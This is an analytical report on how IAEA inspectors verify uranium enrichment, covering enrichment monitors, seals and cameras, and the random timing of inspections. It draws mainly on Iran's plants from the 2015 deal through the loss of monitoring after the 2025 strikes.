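*On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes the most detailed published test of OLEM's components, which took place at Oak Ridge in August 2014. The team pumped UF6 around a closed loop that included a stainless steel pipe about 4 cm across. They used gas at five enrichment levels (0.71, 2.97, 4.62, 6.0 and 93.7%) and changed the pressure in steps between about 6 and 57 Torr. The detector recorded a spectrum every ten minutes, and the team averaged the spectra at each pressure.

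The team calculated the calibration constant from the 4.62% gas, for which it had the most pressure steps, and used the other four levels as a check. The uncertainty in the constant was 1.3 to 2.6%, depending on how the software extracted the count from the spectrum. March-Leuba and colleagues concluded that the constant held across the whole range of enrichment levels.

The published count rates suggest that the agreement was less close than the uncertainty implies. For the 6.0% gas at the two higher pressures, methods that add up all the counts in an energy range give about 5.5 to 5.7%, while methods that isolate the 186 keV peak give about 5.9 to 6.3%. Errors of this size would not hide a rise from 3.67% to 4.8%, but they would matter in a dispute about whether a plant was enriching to 3.6% or 3.8%.

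Counting for longer reduces the relative random error, because radioactive decay is random and a count of N events has a typical error of √N. In the same test, the 4.62% gas at the highest pressure produced about 13.8 net counts per second with one of the simpler methods, on top of a background of about 11.8. Ten minutes of counting gives about 15,400 counts including background, with a random error of about 124, or 1.5% of the counts from the gas. Over two hours the error falls to about 0.4%. The pressure reading, the background estimate and the calibration add errors that longer counting does not necessarily remove.

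A working plant is a harder test than a laboratory loop because it has vibration, changing temperatures and years of deposits. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012), a report by Los Alamos National Laboratory and Urenco on their own trial, describes a related instrument tested at Capenhurst. Its accuracy was normally better than 1% of the reading, and it detected changes in enrichment quickly. The paper also reports some unexplained jumps of about 2%, possibly from clock errors, and says that analysing the data was slow and expensive.

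| Test | Pipe | Counting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEMO at Almelo | Aluminium, between 12 and 22 cm across | One day on tails, two days on product | Scatter about as large as counting statistics predict |
| CHEM at Portsmouth, product | 20.32 cm | At least 30 minutes recommended | Average of 7.8%, ± 0.7 percentage points |
| CHEM at Portsmouth, highly enriched feed | 7.62 cm | At least 120 minutes recommended | Calibration constant uncertain by 10% or more |
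| Los Alamos monitor at Capenhurst | Pipe in a working plant | Continuous | Normally within 1% of the reading, with some jumps of about 2% |
| OLEM components at Oak Ridge | 1.5-inch stainless steel | Ten-minute spectra, averaged | Calibration constant uncertain by 1.3 to 2.6% |

### Virtual OLEM and the next instrument

Researchers cannot make a commercial plant run badly just to test a monitor, so Smith and colleagues built a simulator called Virtual OLEM. It generates artificial gamma-ray spectra, pressures and temperatures for chosen plant conditions, then runs the same analysis software as the real instrument. The team compared the simulator's predictions with measurements on a 4-inch aluminium pipe at Oak Ridge. The simulated count rates were 5 to 7% too low for gas at 0.71% and 6.0% enrichment. They were about 30% too low for very depleted gas at 0.2%, probably because the signal was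 so weak that small errors in the background mattered.

The IAEA wanted total uncertainties of no more than 1% of the reading for product, 2% for feed and 3% for tails. Smith and colleagues simulated 3,000 cylinder fillings for each of eight combinations of enrichment level and deposit thickness, with a reading every two hours. The random error was well within the targets in clean pipes at higher pressures, but the targets were hard to meet with heavy deposits and low pressure, especially for feed and tails. The simulations covered only random errors, while the targets also include errors such as detector drift, so the results do not establish that a real monitor would meet the targets.

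Unusual conditions caused larger errors. When the simulated background radiation suddenly increased tenfold, as might happen when workers park a full cylinder nearby, the enrichment reading was wrong for about eight to ten hours, and the first readings were too high. An inspector who sees a sudden jump therefore has to rule out innocent explanations before concluding that the gas's enrichment has changed.

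Deposits are still the main weakness. *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, January 2026) describes a prototype successor to OLEM, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES). James Ely leads its development and earlier led the IAEA team that turned the OLEM prototype into a field instrument. He says that separating gas from deposits in OLEM data takes expert analysts and adds uncertainty to the result.

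UGES replaces the single sodium iodide detector with an array of smaller cadmium zinc telluride detectors behind collimators of two shapes. The two kinds of collimator admit different proportions of rays from the gas and from the wall, so the instrument can calculate both signals without waiting for the pressure to change. It is about half the size and weight of OLEM. PNNL had tested it in the laboratory and was about to start a longer trial at a site in the United Kingdom, where deposits would have time to build up in the pipes. It is reasonable to expect UGES to be more accurate in service, but this will remain unconfirmed until that trial produces results.

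### The installation at Natanz

The IAEA sped up OLEM's development because of the 2015 deal and announced its installation at Natanz's Fuel Enrichment Plant on 16 January 2016, the day the deal's limits took effect. The monitor measured gas in the pipes leaving the cascades. The IAEA put the components in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, with a paint that would show tampering attempts, and connected them to a computer in a sealed cabinet on site.

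Before the online enrichment monitor, the IAEA relied on samples that it had to ship from Iran to its laboratories in Austria. Sampling and analysis could take three weeks or longer. The monitor calculated the enrichment level on site, including between visits. The IAEA still planned to take some samples, because laboratory analysis is more precise.

The monitors were clearly useful in July 2019, when Iran exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit. On 7 July, Iran gave the IAEA updated design information with a maximum enrichment of 5% for the plant, and on 8 July it estimated that the product was at about 4.5%. That day, the agency used its monitors to verify that Iran was enriching above 3.67% (IAEA, 2019) and took samples. At constant P/T, a rise from 3.67% to 4.5% increases net counts by about 23%, far more than the errors in the Oak Ridge and Capenhurst tests.

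This episode shows that inspectors could confirm a change in enrichment level within a day at a working plant. Iran had announced the change, so the episode does not show that the IAEA would have noticed a secret one as quickly. The IAEA also did not use the monitors to establish how the cascades were connected.

### Enrichment level and layout

Some reconfigurations would greatly change the reading. For example, two identical cascades might each enrich natural uranium to 3.67%, which multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 5.3. If the operator fed the product of one into the other, and the second multiplied the ratio by the same factor, the final product would be enriched to about 17%. A monitor on a pipe carrying only that product would record about 4.6 times as many net counts as it would for 3.67% product at the same P/T, though real cascades would deviate somewhat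 from this calculation.

Other reconfigurations could leave the product reading unchanged. If the six new production lines at the Natanz pilot plant made product of the same enrichment level whether they ran separately or in pairs, a working monitor on the product header would give the same reading for both arrangements. The pipes that join one cascade to another are inside the hall, and *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) describes OLEM as a monitor for pipes outside the hall.

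Lebrun and colleagues note that OLEM can measure the feed entering a cascade hall and the tails leaving it, as well as the product. Monitoring feed and tails can reveal changes that a product monitor would miss. When Iran switched two Fordow cascades from 5% to 20% feed in December 2024, for example, a monitor on a pipe supplying only those cascades would have shown a fourfold increase in enrichment, while one on the product pipe would have shown no change. Even with correct readings of all three, inspectors would face the same limit as with a mass balance, because different cascade layouts can produce the same enrichment levels at the boundary of the hall.

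The older position, on the outlet of each cascade, would give more information about layout. If cascade A sent all its product to cascade B through a pipe inside the hall, A's usual outlet would carry no gas. A CEMO on that outlet should record the loss, as the detectors at Capenhurst did during interruptions. Inspectors could then ask why A appeared idle while its machines were still spinning. On a header shared by ten cascades, losing one cascade's output would be a much smaller change and would not by itself alter the enrichment level.

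A change in the reading is also weak evidence of new piping. Baker and colleagues explain that operators change the enrichment level to suit their customers by altering a cascade's settings, and that the cascade takes some hours to settle at the new level. According to Urenco (2026), Capenhurst produced uranium at 7% in the spring of 2026, during a five-day trial of a new product range above the usual 5%. The British nuclear regulator had given permission, so a monitor there would have shown a large rise for a legitimate reason. An inspector who saw the same rise at a plant that had not declared such a change would know that the enrichment level was wrong, which is more urgent, but would still have to visit the hall to find out how the operator had raised it.

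### What flow, pressure and cylinder weights add

OLEM measures pressure only to calculate density. Pressure is a poor guide to how much uranium a plant is making, because it rises and falls each time the operator changes a cylinder, and the same pressure can occur at fast or slow flow. To calculate quantities, inspectors need either a flow measurement or the changing weight of the cylinders at the feed and collection points. Load cells (electronic scales) under the cylinders can measure that weight. Younkin, Rowe and Garner proposed combining such weights with OLEM readings to check the balance of each isotope.

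Combining enrichment and weight measurements can expose inconsistencies that neither would reveal alone. Suppose a plant feeds in 100 kg of natural uranium at 0.71%, makes product at 3.67% and leaves tails at an assumed 0.4%. The mass balance gives about 9.5 kg of product. If the product rises to 4.8% with the same feed and tails, the output should fall to about 7.1 kg. If the scales still show 9.5 kg, inspectors would expect to find that the extra uranium-235 came either from tails that had dropped to about 0.28% or from feed that was richer or larger than declared. They could check the first possibility with a monitor on the tails pipe.

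Liu, Lv and Ying (2016) write in *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs* that, for a plant that takes in natural uranium, separative work capacity can be calculated continuously from the flow of product and the enrichment levels of product and tails. An unexplained rise in capacity could mean that the operator had added machines or was running the existing ones differently, while a fall could mean that some had stopped or that a new arrangement was less efficient. Because the calculation is continuous, inspectors would also know roughly when the change happened.

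Urenco supported continuous monitoring, but inspectors at its plants also checked the layout itself by walking through the cascade halls and comparing the pipework with drawings and photographs they kept on site under seal.

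## Seals, cameras and stored equipment: the record of deployed surveillance

At Urenco's plants, inspectors used a seal on the drawings and photographs to confirm that nobody had swapped them between visits. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras to check whether anyone has touched equipment while inspectors were away. In Iran, it relied on them to track the pipes, valves and centrifuges that Iran removed from its plants under the 2015 deal. That surveillance was fully operational for about five years.

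### What an intact seal proves

A seal is a fastening that nobody can open without leaving a trace, though it doesn't stop anyone from breaking it. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, describes what an inspector has to check before concluding that nobody has opened a sealed crate, cabinet or valve: the seal's identity, its condition, and the enclosure around the sealed item. Someone could replace the seal with a copy or cut a hole in the back of the crate.

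An intact seal proves only that the part it closes stayed closed. Suppose inspectors seal a valve shut on the pipe between cascades A and B. If the seal is intact, the operator did not open the valve, but gas could still have gone from A to B by another route, such as a second pipe attached at unsealed joints. To rule out a reconfiguration with seals alone, inspectors would need to identify and seal every possible route.

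Fournier describes four main types of seal.

- **Metal cap seals** had been in service for more than 30 years by 2016, and the IAEA distributed and checked about 16,000 a year. Each has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff record before issuing it. Inspectors replace the seal on a visit and take the old one to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record.
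- **COBRA seals** use a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern that is unique to that seal. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and again on each visit, and can compare the two on the spot. They usually pair a COBRA seal with a metal cap.
- **Electronic seals** send pulses of light around a loop of fibre at short intervals, and record the date, time and duration of any opening in an encrypted memory. Inspectors can read them remotely.
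- **Laser mapping** needs no attached device. A scanner records the fine surface of the weld that closes a container, and inspectors scan the weld again later to see whether it has changed.

For detecting reconfigurations, the main difference between metal and electronic seals is that electronic seals record when they are opened and closed. An operator could open a valve on Monday, run two cascades together for three days and close it again before an inspector came on Friday. A broken metal seal would show only that somebody had opened the valve. An electronic seal would also show when and for how long, and could alert inspectors on Monday if the IAEA was receiving its data. Electronic seals also suit equipment that the operator sometimes has a good reason to open, because the IAEA can let the operator detach and reattach the seal, then compare the recorded openings with the declared work.

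### Cameras

The IAEA uses cameras to monitor things that have to move. The cameras take still pictures at set intervals instead of filming, which saves battery power and makes the results easier to review. According to Fournier, the interval ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. It can be long in a storage area, where moving anything heavy requires a crane and takes time, and is shorter in an enrichment plant. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and inspectors compare these with what the operator declared. Encryption and tamper-indicating housings protect the pictures.

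A camera pointed at cascade pipework would probably record workers cutting out a section of pipe. It could miss someone closing one valve and opening another within a minute if the next picture was ten minutes away. Even a picture of the valve in its new position would not show whether gas was flowing.

In April 2022, the IAEA switched from seals to cameras to monitor Iran's machines for making rotor tubes and bellows, which are centrifuge parts. Iran had moved the machines to Natanz from a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. The IAEA found its seals still on the machines and concluded that they were not operating. Iran planned to start them on 13 April, so inspectors installed cameras on 12 April and then removed the seals. Seals were enough while the machines were idle, but the IAEA needed to see what they were used for once they were running.

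### The stored pipework

Equipment in storage is the easiest case for both methods, because nothing should happen to it. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had put its excess centrifuges and infrastructure under continuous monitoring in Hall B, part of the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz. The stored equipment included UF6 pipework from the main plant and the infrastructure of the pilot plant's cascade 6. At Fordow, Iran had removed the crossover pipes, as agreed. Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that the last of Fordow's excess equipment reached Natanz a year later.

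Removing a sub-header from storage would have broken a seal, if inspectors had sealed it in. Otherwise, any cameras covering the hall would have recorded workers carrying a long piece of pipe. The IAEA did not publish which seals and cameras it used in Hall B, or where it put them.

The deal did, however, let Iran take spare IR-1 centrifuges from the store to replace failed ones. The IAEA reported that Iran withdrew 97 of them in about three months up to February 2021, or roughly one a day. A seal on the door alone would not have worked, because operators would have kept opening the door for legitimate reasons. The IAEA needed cameras to check that only permitted items left and that they went where they were supposed to.

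A larger weakness was that surveillance of Hall B could establish only that the old pipework was still there, and Iran could obtain pipes elsewhere. In early February 2021 inspectors found that Iran had finished installing sub-headers for 18 new research cascades at Natanz, and later that month they found new sub-headers for two cascades at Fordow. The layouts had not existed in 2016, so Iran had presumably made these sub-headers new. The IAEA's workshop cameras covered rotor tubes and bellows, and its later list of lost monitoring does not include pipe manufacture.

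The IAEA's surveillance of stored equipment made it harder for Iran to secretly reconnect cascades at Fordow, but it did not slow open reconnection. By January 2021, while that surveillance was still working, Iran had joined its six IR-1 cascades there into three interconnected pairs, including cascades whose connecting pipes it had removed five years before. It is not clear from the agency's report whether Iran used old pipes or new ones. Inspectors confirmed the new arrangement by visiting Fordow on 4 January.

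### Why a working cascade hall is harder to seal

Unlike equipment in storage, equipment in an operating hall is handled regularly. Staff isolate cascades for repairs, replace failed machines, and open and close valves to start, stop and adjust the flow. If inspectors sealed every valve and joint that could affect the route of the gas, the operator would constantly have to break seals for routine work, and inspectors could learn little from a broken seal.

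Sealing a few connections is more practical if a rule forbids their use. Under the interim agreement's ban on interconnections at Fordow, the IAEA could treat opening any connecting valve as a violation. This doesn't work when the operator has declared several arrangements and may switch among them. A permanent seal on the valves of Fordow's cascade with modified sub-headers would have prevented the switching they were meant to allow, though an electronic seal could in principle have recorded each switch.

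Cameras avoid the problem of broken seals, but there is little public evidence that the IAEA had any pointed at cascade connections after 2021. Fournier lists the usual positions as storage areas, spent fuel ponds and transit points. In its reports on the cameras it installed in Iran under the 2015 deal, the IAEA mentions centrifuge testing, component workshops, stored equipment and the production of uranium concentrate, but not the piping of a running cascade. The IAEA had other cameras in Iran under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement, but their positions are not public. Iran's atomic energy organisation said in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International that almost "no surveillance cameras" were in use at the Natanz enrichment centre. The statement is only weak evidence because Iran had an interest in playing down the monitoring, but nothing the IAEA has published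 contradicts it.

The IAEA learned about cascade connections mainly from visits. On 31 August 2022, more than two months after its extra cameras were removed, it could still confirm that the configuration of the 30 original IR-1 cascades at Natanz had not changed.

### Recording without watching, 2021–2022

Iran stopped carrying out the deal's monitoring measures on 23 February 2021, but the cameras stayed on. Two days earlier in Tehran, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had agreed to a temporary arrangement under which the equipment would continue recording but Iran would keep the recordings. Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that Iran would hand over the data if the United States and others fully lifted sanctions within three months, and would otherwise "erase them forever".

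Sanctions stayed in place, but Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement. Inspectors visited about every three months to service the equipment. In September 2021, RFE/RL reported, the two sides agreed to replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under joint seals. In September 2022 the IAEA still described the recordings as under its seal in Iran, so Iran had apparently not carried out its threat.

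This arrangement preserved evidence but gave the IAEA no warning. If Iran had removed sub-headers from Hall B in March 2021, a camera would have recorded it, but the IAEA would not have known. The same was true of the electronic seals, whose data the agency could no longer read. The agency could use the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal, and then only to reconstruct past activity.

The surveillance record has a gap at the Karaj centrifuge workshop. In June 2021 an attack widely attributed to Israel damaged the workshop and destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran could not produce the footage from the destroyed camera, and it removed the other three. *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (Sinaiee, 2021) reports that Iran refused replacements for months because it suspected security breaches, then agreed to them in December. The IAEA could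 not rule out that Iran had made centrifuge parts at Karaj in the meantime. It concluded that it could no longer recover a complete record of rotor and bellows production, though the remaining footage could still help it test Iran's declarations.

### What the IAEA removed in June 2022

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that monitoring equipment beyond what Iran's safeguards agreement required would have to be removed. Arms Control Association analysts describe this as retaliation for a resolution by the IAEA's Board of Governors criticizing Iran, although Iran began disconnecting equipment before the vote. IRNA's *Iran Stops IAEA's Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022) gives Iran's own explanation, which was that it had allowed the monitoring out of goodwill but the agency had treated it as a duty.

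IAEA inspectors took down the cameras at Iran's request between 9 and 11 June and stored them at each site under the agency's seals, although news reports often describe Iran as removing them. The inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant. The agency's two reports on the removal do not give the number of cameras at each site, but they identify most of the places and what the equipment was for.

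| Place | What the equipment monitored | Date of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Centre | Site of mechanical tests on centrifuges | 9 June |
| Two workshops at Isfahan | Manufacture of centrifuge components | 9 June |
| Workshop at Natanz | Manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows | 9–11 June |
| Fuel Enrichment Plant, Natanz | Stored centrifuges and infrastructure, and the enrichment level of gas | 10 June |
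| Heavy Water Production Plant, Khondab | Flow of heavy water | By 11 June |
| Uranium concentrate production, site not named | Amount of concentrate produced | 11 June |

The loss at the Fuel Enrichment Plant mattered most for detecting changes in cascade connections. From 10 June, nobody was recording what happened to the stored pipework any longer, and the enrichment monitor, whose data the IAEA had been unable to access for 16 months, stopped working.

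Much ordinary safeguards work continued. Grossi said that "forty-something" cameras would stay active in Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). In August the IAEA still had seals or cameras on the 20% and 60% uranium that Iran stored at a fuel plant in Isfahan. Inspectors also had regular access to all three enrichment plants. The IAEA therefore knew much more about Iran's uranium and installed cascades than about the parts Iran could use to build new cascades.

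### Continuity of knowledge

"Continuity of knowledge" is inspectors' term for an unbroken record of what has happened to equipment or material. It is hard to restore once lost, because a count made today shows what is present, while inspectors usually need to know whether something is missing.

Simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let S be the number of centrifuges on the last day of complete records, M the number made since then, L the number broken or destroyed, and C the number that inspectors count when they return. The number unaccounted for is then:

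U = S + M − L − C

Suppose S was 20,000, and Iran declares that it has since made 3,000 machines and lost 1,500. If inspectors count 21,500, U is zero. But if Iran actually made 3,300, then 300 machines are missing even though the count still matches the declaration. Inspectors could detect the difference only with an independent record of M, which the workshop cameras had been supplying.

The IAEA's assessments grew more pessimistic as the gap lengthened. On 9 June 2022 it thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if its equipment was back within three to four weeks. In September, when more than 12 weeks had passed, it wrote that "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming the centrifuge inventory, even if Iran supplied all its records and the stored footage proved complete. Shortly before the bombing in 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity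 of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that this continuity would "not be possible to restore".

Stored pipework is somewhat easier to account for than centrifuges, because the IAEA had a list of what went into Hall B. If inspectors returned and found every item, they would know that none was missing that day, but Iran could have taken some of it out and put it back, copied it or made more.

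Inspectors can check how cascades are connected in a single visit by looking at the pipes, and a gap in last month's record does not make that observation less reliable. But they cannot recover how the cascades were connected during the gap. The uranium may hold clues, because a plant that briefly ran its cascades in sequence may have made material at an undeclared enrichment level. As the mass balance showed, though, different layouts can give the same product, so a temporary change between such layouts could leave no evidence.

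### After the bombing

Besides the three enrichment plants, the attacks of June 2025 struck four other facilities that held nuclear material and a reactor under construction. Iran has kept inspectors out of all of them since. The agency had also been tracking uranium there, including most of the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% that is now the main concern. According to a report quoted in The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the bombed sites. Guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had missed about 17 months in a row.

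Inspections elsewhere nearly stopped too. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and has no cascades. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) mentions earlier inspections at some of the 13 facilities that the attacks had not affected. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) is therefore probably wrong to call Bushehr the only site inspected since June 2025.

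The plant at Isfahan is a special case because the IAEA has no earlier knowledge of it. Inspectors had planned to go there on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. As Reuters reported in November 2026, Iran has not let them see the design plans either, and the agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. If cascades are running there, nobody outside Iran has a declared layout to compare them with.

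Iran's stated reason is the danger of further attacks. In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, it refused to discuss monitoring amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats by the President of the United States". It also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and questioned whether the IAEA could keep what it learned confidential. Iran said it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect.

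The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and, citing Grossi, said there was "no current technical reason" why inspectors could not return. This does not really answer Iran's objection, which is about security rather than physical access. Iran's fear is understandable, because a list of surviving equipment and uranium would help anyone planning another strike. But the same argument would excuse Iran from inspection for as long as it felt threatened, and the longer inspectors stay away, the less they can verify when they return. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" as a way to begin.

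### Proposals for a new baseline

If inspectors return, they will need a new baseline for their records. In *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, Schiff (2026) describes what this would require. She wrote in July 2026, shortly after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum giving negotiators 60 days to reach a deal. That period ended well before November.

Schiff treats the centrifuges Iran has made without monitoring since 2021 separately from what has happened to its declared uranium since 2025. She wants Iran to declare which centrifuges it made, where it moved them, and any enrichment plants it built in secret. Inspectors would then count and individually tag rotors, bellows and the machines that make them, and compare the totals with purchase records and staff interviews. For the uranium, Iran would declare the location, quantity and chemical form of everything it held at each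 enrichment level. Checking this could involve digging out collapsed tunnels. She also wants the agreement to name the sites inspectors may visit, so that Iran could not contest each request.

In the equation above, the declaration would supply Iran's figures for M and L, and the tagging would determine C. The purchase records would partly check M without relying on Iran's word alone. An order for enough carbon fibre to make 3,300 rotors would be hard to explain if Iran had declared 3,000. Schiff cites an Iran Watch estimate that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025, over 1,300 advanced machines would be unaccounted for, enough for a small secret plant.

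She does not expect the result to be complete. The strikes probably destroyed some records, several of the scientists who knew the programme best are dead, and Iran had kept information within small groups. Even a fully cooperative government might not be able to say exactly what it had made. The bombing also made L uncertain, because it may be impossible to check a claim that machines or uranium were crushed under a mountain.

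None of Schiff's measures directly concerns how cascades are connected. The IAEA could check the connections only if Iran gave it up-to-date design information for every plant that Iran still had or was rebuilding, and let inspectors compare that information with the installed pipes, which they have never done at Isfahan.

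## Inspector visits and samples: theory of random inspection and practice in cascade halls

The IAEA relied mainly on visits to learn how Iran's cascades were connected, because an inspector standing in a cascade hall can see the whole layout, including pipes that no instrument monitors. But a visit lasts only hours, and an operator might change the pipes after one visit and change them back before the next. Visits are therefore more useful when they are frequent and hard for the operator to predict. Inspectors can also take samples, which sometimes preserve evidence of what a plant did between visits.

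### What a person can see that a meter cannot

In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) worked out how an operator might misuse a large commercial plant. Their hypothetical plant has 80 cascades, in eight units of ten, and could fuel about 30 large reactors. The operator reconnects the ten cascades of one unit so that nine feed the tenth, without changing the piping inside any cascade. The nine take 5% enriched uranium from the other seven units and enrich it to 33.6%. The tenth enriches that to 94%, which is suitable for weapons.

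Meters on the unit's headers should reveal this change, because the normal flow through at least some of them would have to stop. But the operator could tell the IAEA that the unit was closing for maintenance, and inspectors would then expect the meters to show no flow. An inspector who walked into the hall would still see the new pipes between the cascades, whether or not gas was flowing.

As at Urenco's plants, inspectors compare what they see with photographs of the verified layout. Broadly, they check whether the cascades, headers, valves and sample ports are where the declared design puts them, and whether anyone has added a place to attach a cylinder. They also have a list of the equipment essential to running the plant, which the IAEA draws up when it first examines the design. According to *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), such short visits rely mainly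 on simple checks because the inspectors have little time.

Goldston and colleagues suggest that inspectors also carry neutron detectors. In their scenario, the operator would need extra cylinders to collect the highly enriched product and might hide them in or near the hall. Uranium-234, a rare isotope that becomes more concentrated along with uranium-235, emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of the fluorine in UF6. A centrifuge contains too little gas for its neutrons to be measured easily, but a cylinder holding kilograms of highly enriched UF6 emits many.

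Inspectors need the meters as well as visits, because on a visit they cannot see the enrichment level of the gas inside a pipe. They may also miss a pipe behind a panel or be unable to tell by looking whether a valve is open.

### How inspectors gained access to the halls

For years, governments could not agree on whether inspectors should enter cascade halls, because centrifuge designs are commercial secrets and would also help a country that wanted to make weapons. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disputes over access to sensitive areas and other basic questions delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

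In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Their negotiations were difficult. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme but struggled to agree on a common position. Walker writes that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

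The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Inspectors would have "limited frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas and would do other work outside them. The rules would apply equally to every technology holder, presumably because no company wanted to reveal more than its competitors did. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presents this arrangement as the best available way to make inspections credible while protecting secrets and limiting the burden on operators.

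Under this compromise, infrequent visits protect the technology but also give an operator longer periods without an inspector in the hall. Although the visits are unannounced, Goldston and colleagues write that inspectors enter the hall on two hours' notice. That is too short to cut out and replace a set of pipes, but it may be long enough to close one valve and open another.

### How much material, and how soon

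The IAEA bases the frequency of inspections on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon. It starts with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

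The agency then estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. This is one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, such as UF6, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20%. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on conversion times. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency defines these goals as target detection times for each category of material and uses them to decide how often to inspect. This is why it requires monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, which inspectors have been unable to make in Iran since June 2025. Conversion is estimated to take one to three weeks, so even if inspectors made every monthly check, a well-prepared state could finish its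 metal parts before being detected.

If inspectors visited a plant only as often as its declared low-enriched product required, their visits would be much too infrequent if the operator reconnected the cascades to make highly enriched uranium. In a scenario described by Goldston and colleagues, the reconnected plant makes 12 significant quantities a month, or 17 if the operator has saved ten days' production of 5% enriched uranium. They estimate that reconnecting the cascades, letting the gas settle and making the first significant quantity might take only days.

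Iran's plants were much smaller. The 19.2 kg of 60% UF6 that the Natanz pilot plant made in just over three months in early 2025 contained at most about 7.8 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. At that rate, five days would yield about 0.4 kg. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, argued that Iran would need many years, or even decades, to make enough material for a weapon by cheating at its declared plants. Their argument was plausible for plants starting from natural uranium under the limits of the 2015 deal, but it is much less reassuring for a plant with a large stock of partly enriched uranium. In August 2015, according to Physics Today, 29 American scientists wrote that the 20% uranium Iran had accumulated before the deal could have been enriched to weapons grade within a few weeks.

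For a small plant, inspectors may need to find a short reconfiguration even if it produces little uranium, since it breaks a declaration or tests a new arrangement. A monthly timeliness goal does not help much because it concerns how much material could be missing, and operators could change the pipes several times in a month.

Iran's safeguards agreement allows more frequent visits. For a plant that handles uranium enriched above 5%, the annual ceiling on routine inspections is at least 450 person-days. A person-day is one inspector's visit of up to eight hours. Two inspectors visiting every five days would use about 146 person-days a year. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at such plants, but may make some without notice.

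### Inspection as a game

Since the early 1960s, mathematicians have studied how to time inspections, at first for arms control. They usually treat the problem as a game between an inspector with a limited number of visits and an operator who might break the rules and who chooses the best moment to do it. The operator's choice of timing distinguishes inspection from ordinary quality control, where no one chooses when a machine fails.

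The best schedule depends on the assumptions. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, sort the models by four questions:

- Does the inspector want to detect a violation as early as possible, or only within some critical time?
- Can visits happen at any moment, or only at certain times?
- Do the two sides fix their plans at the start, or adapt as they go?
- Can a visit miss a violation or raise a false alarm?

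Much of this work starts from a model that Diamond published in 1982 in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*. In Avenhaus and Krieger's version, the inspector carries out thorough inspections at the beginning and end of a period, such as a year, and makes a fixed number of shorter visits in between. The operator knows the number of visits but cannot observe them. A violation continues until the inspector finds it, and any visit after it starts is certain to find it. The inspector tries to minimize the expected delay before detection, while the operator tries to maximize it.

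Suppose there is one short visit in a year. The inspector should draw a random number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and make the visit at this point in the year:

t = 1 − e^(−u)

If u is 0.5, for example, t is about 0.39, which is late May. Since u cannot exceed 1, the visit always comes within the first 63% of the year. The operator's best reply is to start the violation immediately with a probability of 37%, and otherwise to start at a random moment before the 63% point. Starting later would gain little, because the thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find the violation. If both sides play this way, the average delay before detection is 37% of a year, or about 4.4 months.

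More visits shorten the delay. With k short visits a year, the average delay is very close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year. For 73 visits, or about one every five days, that is 2.5 days.

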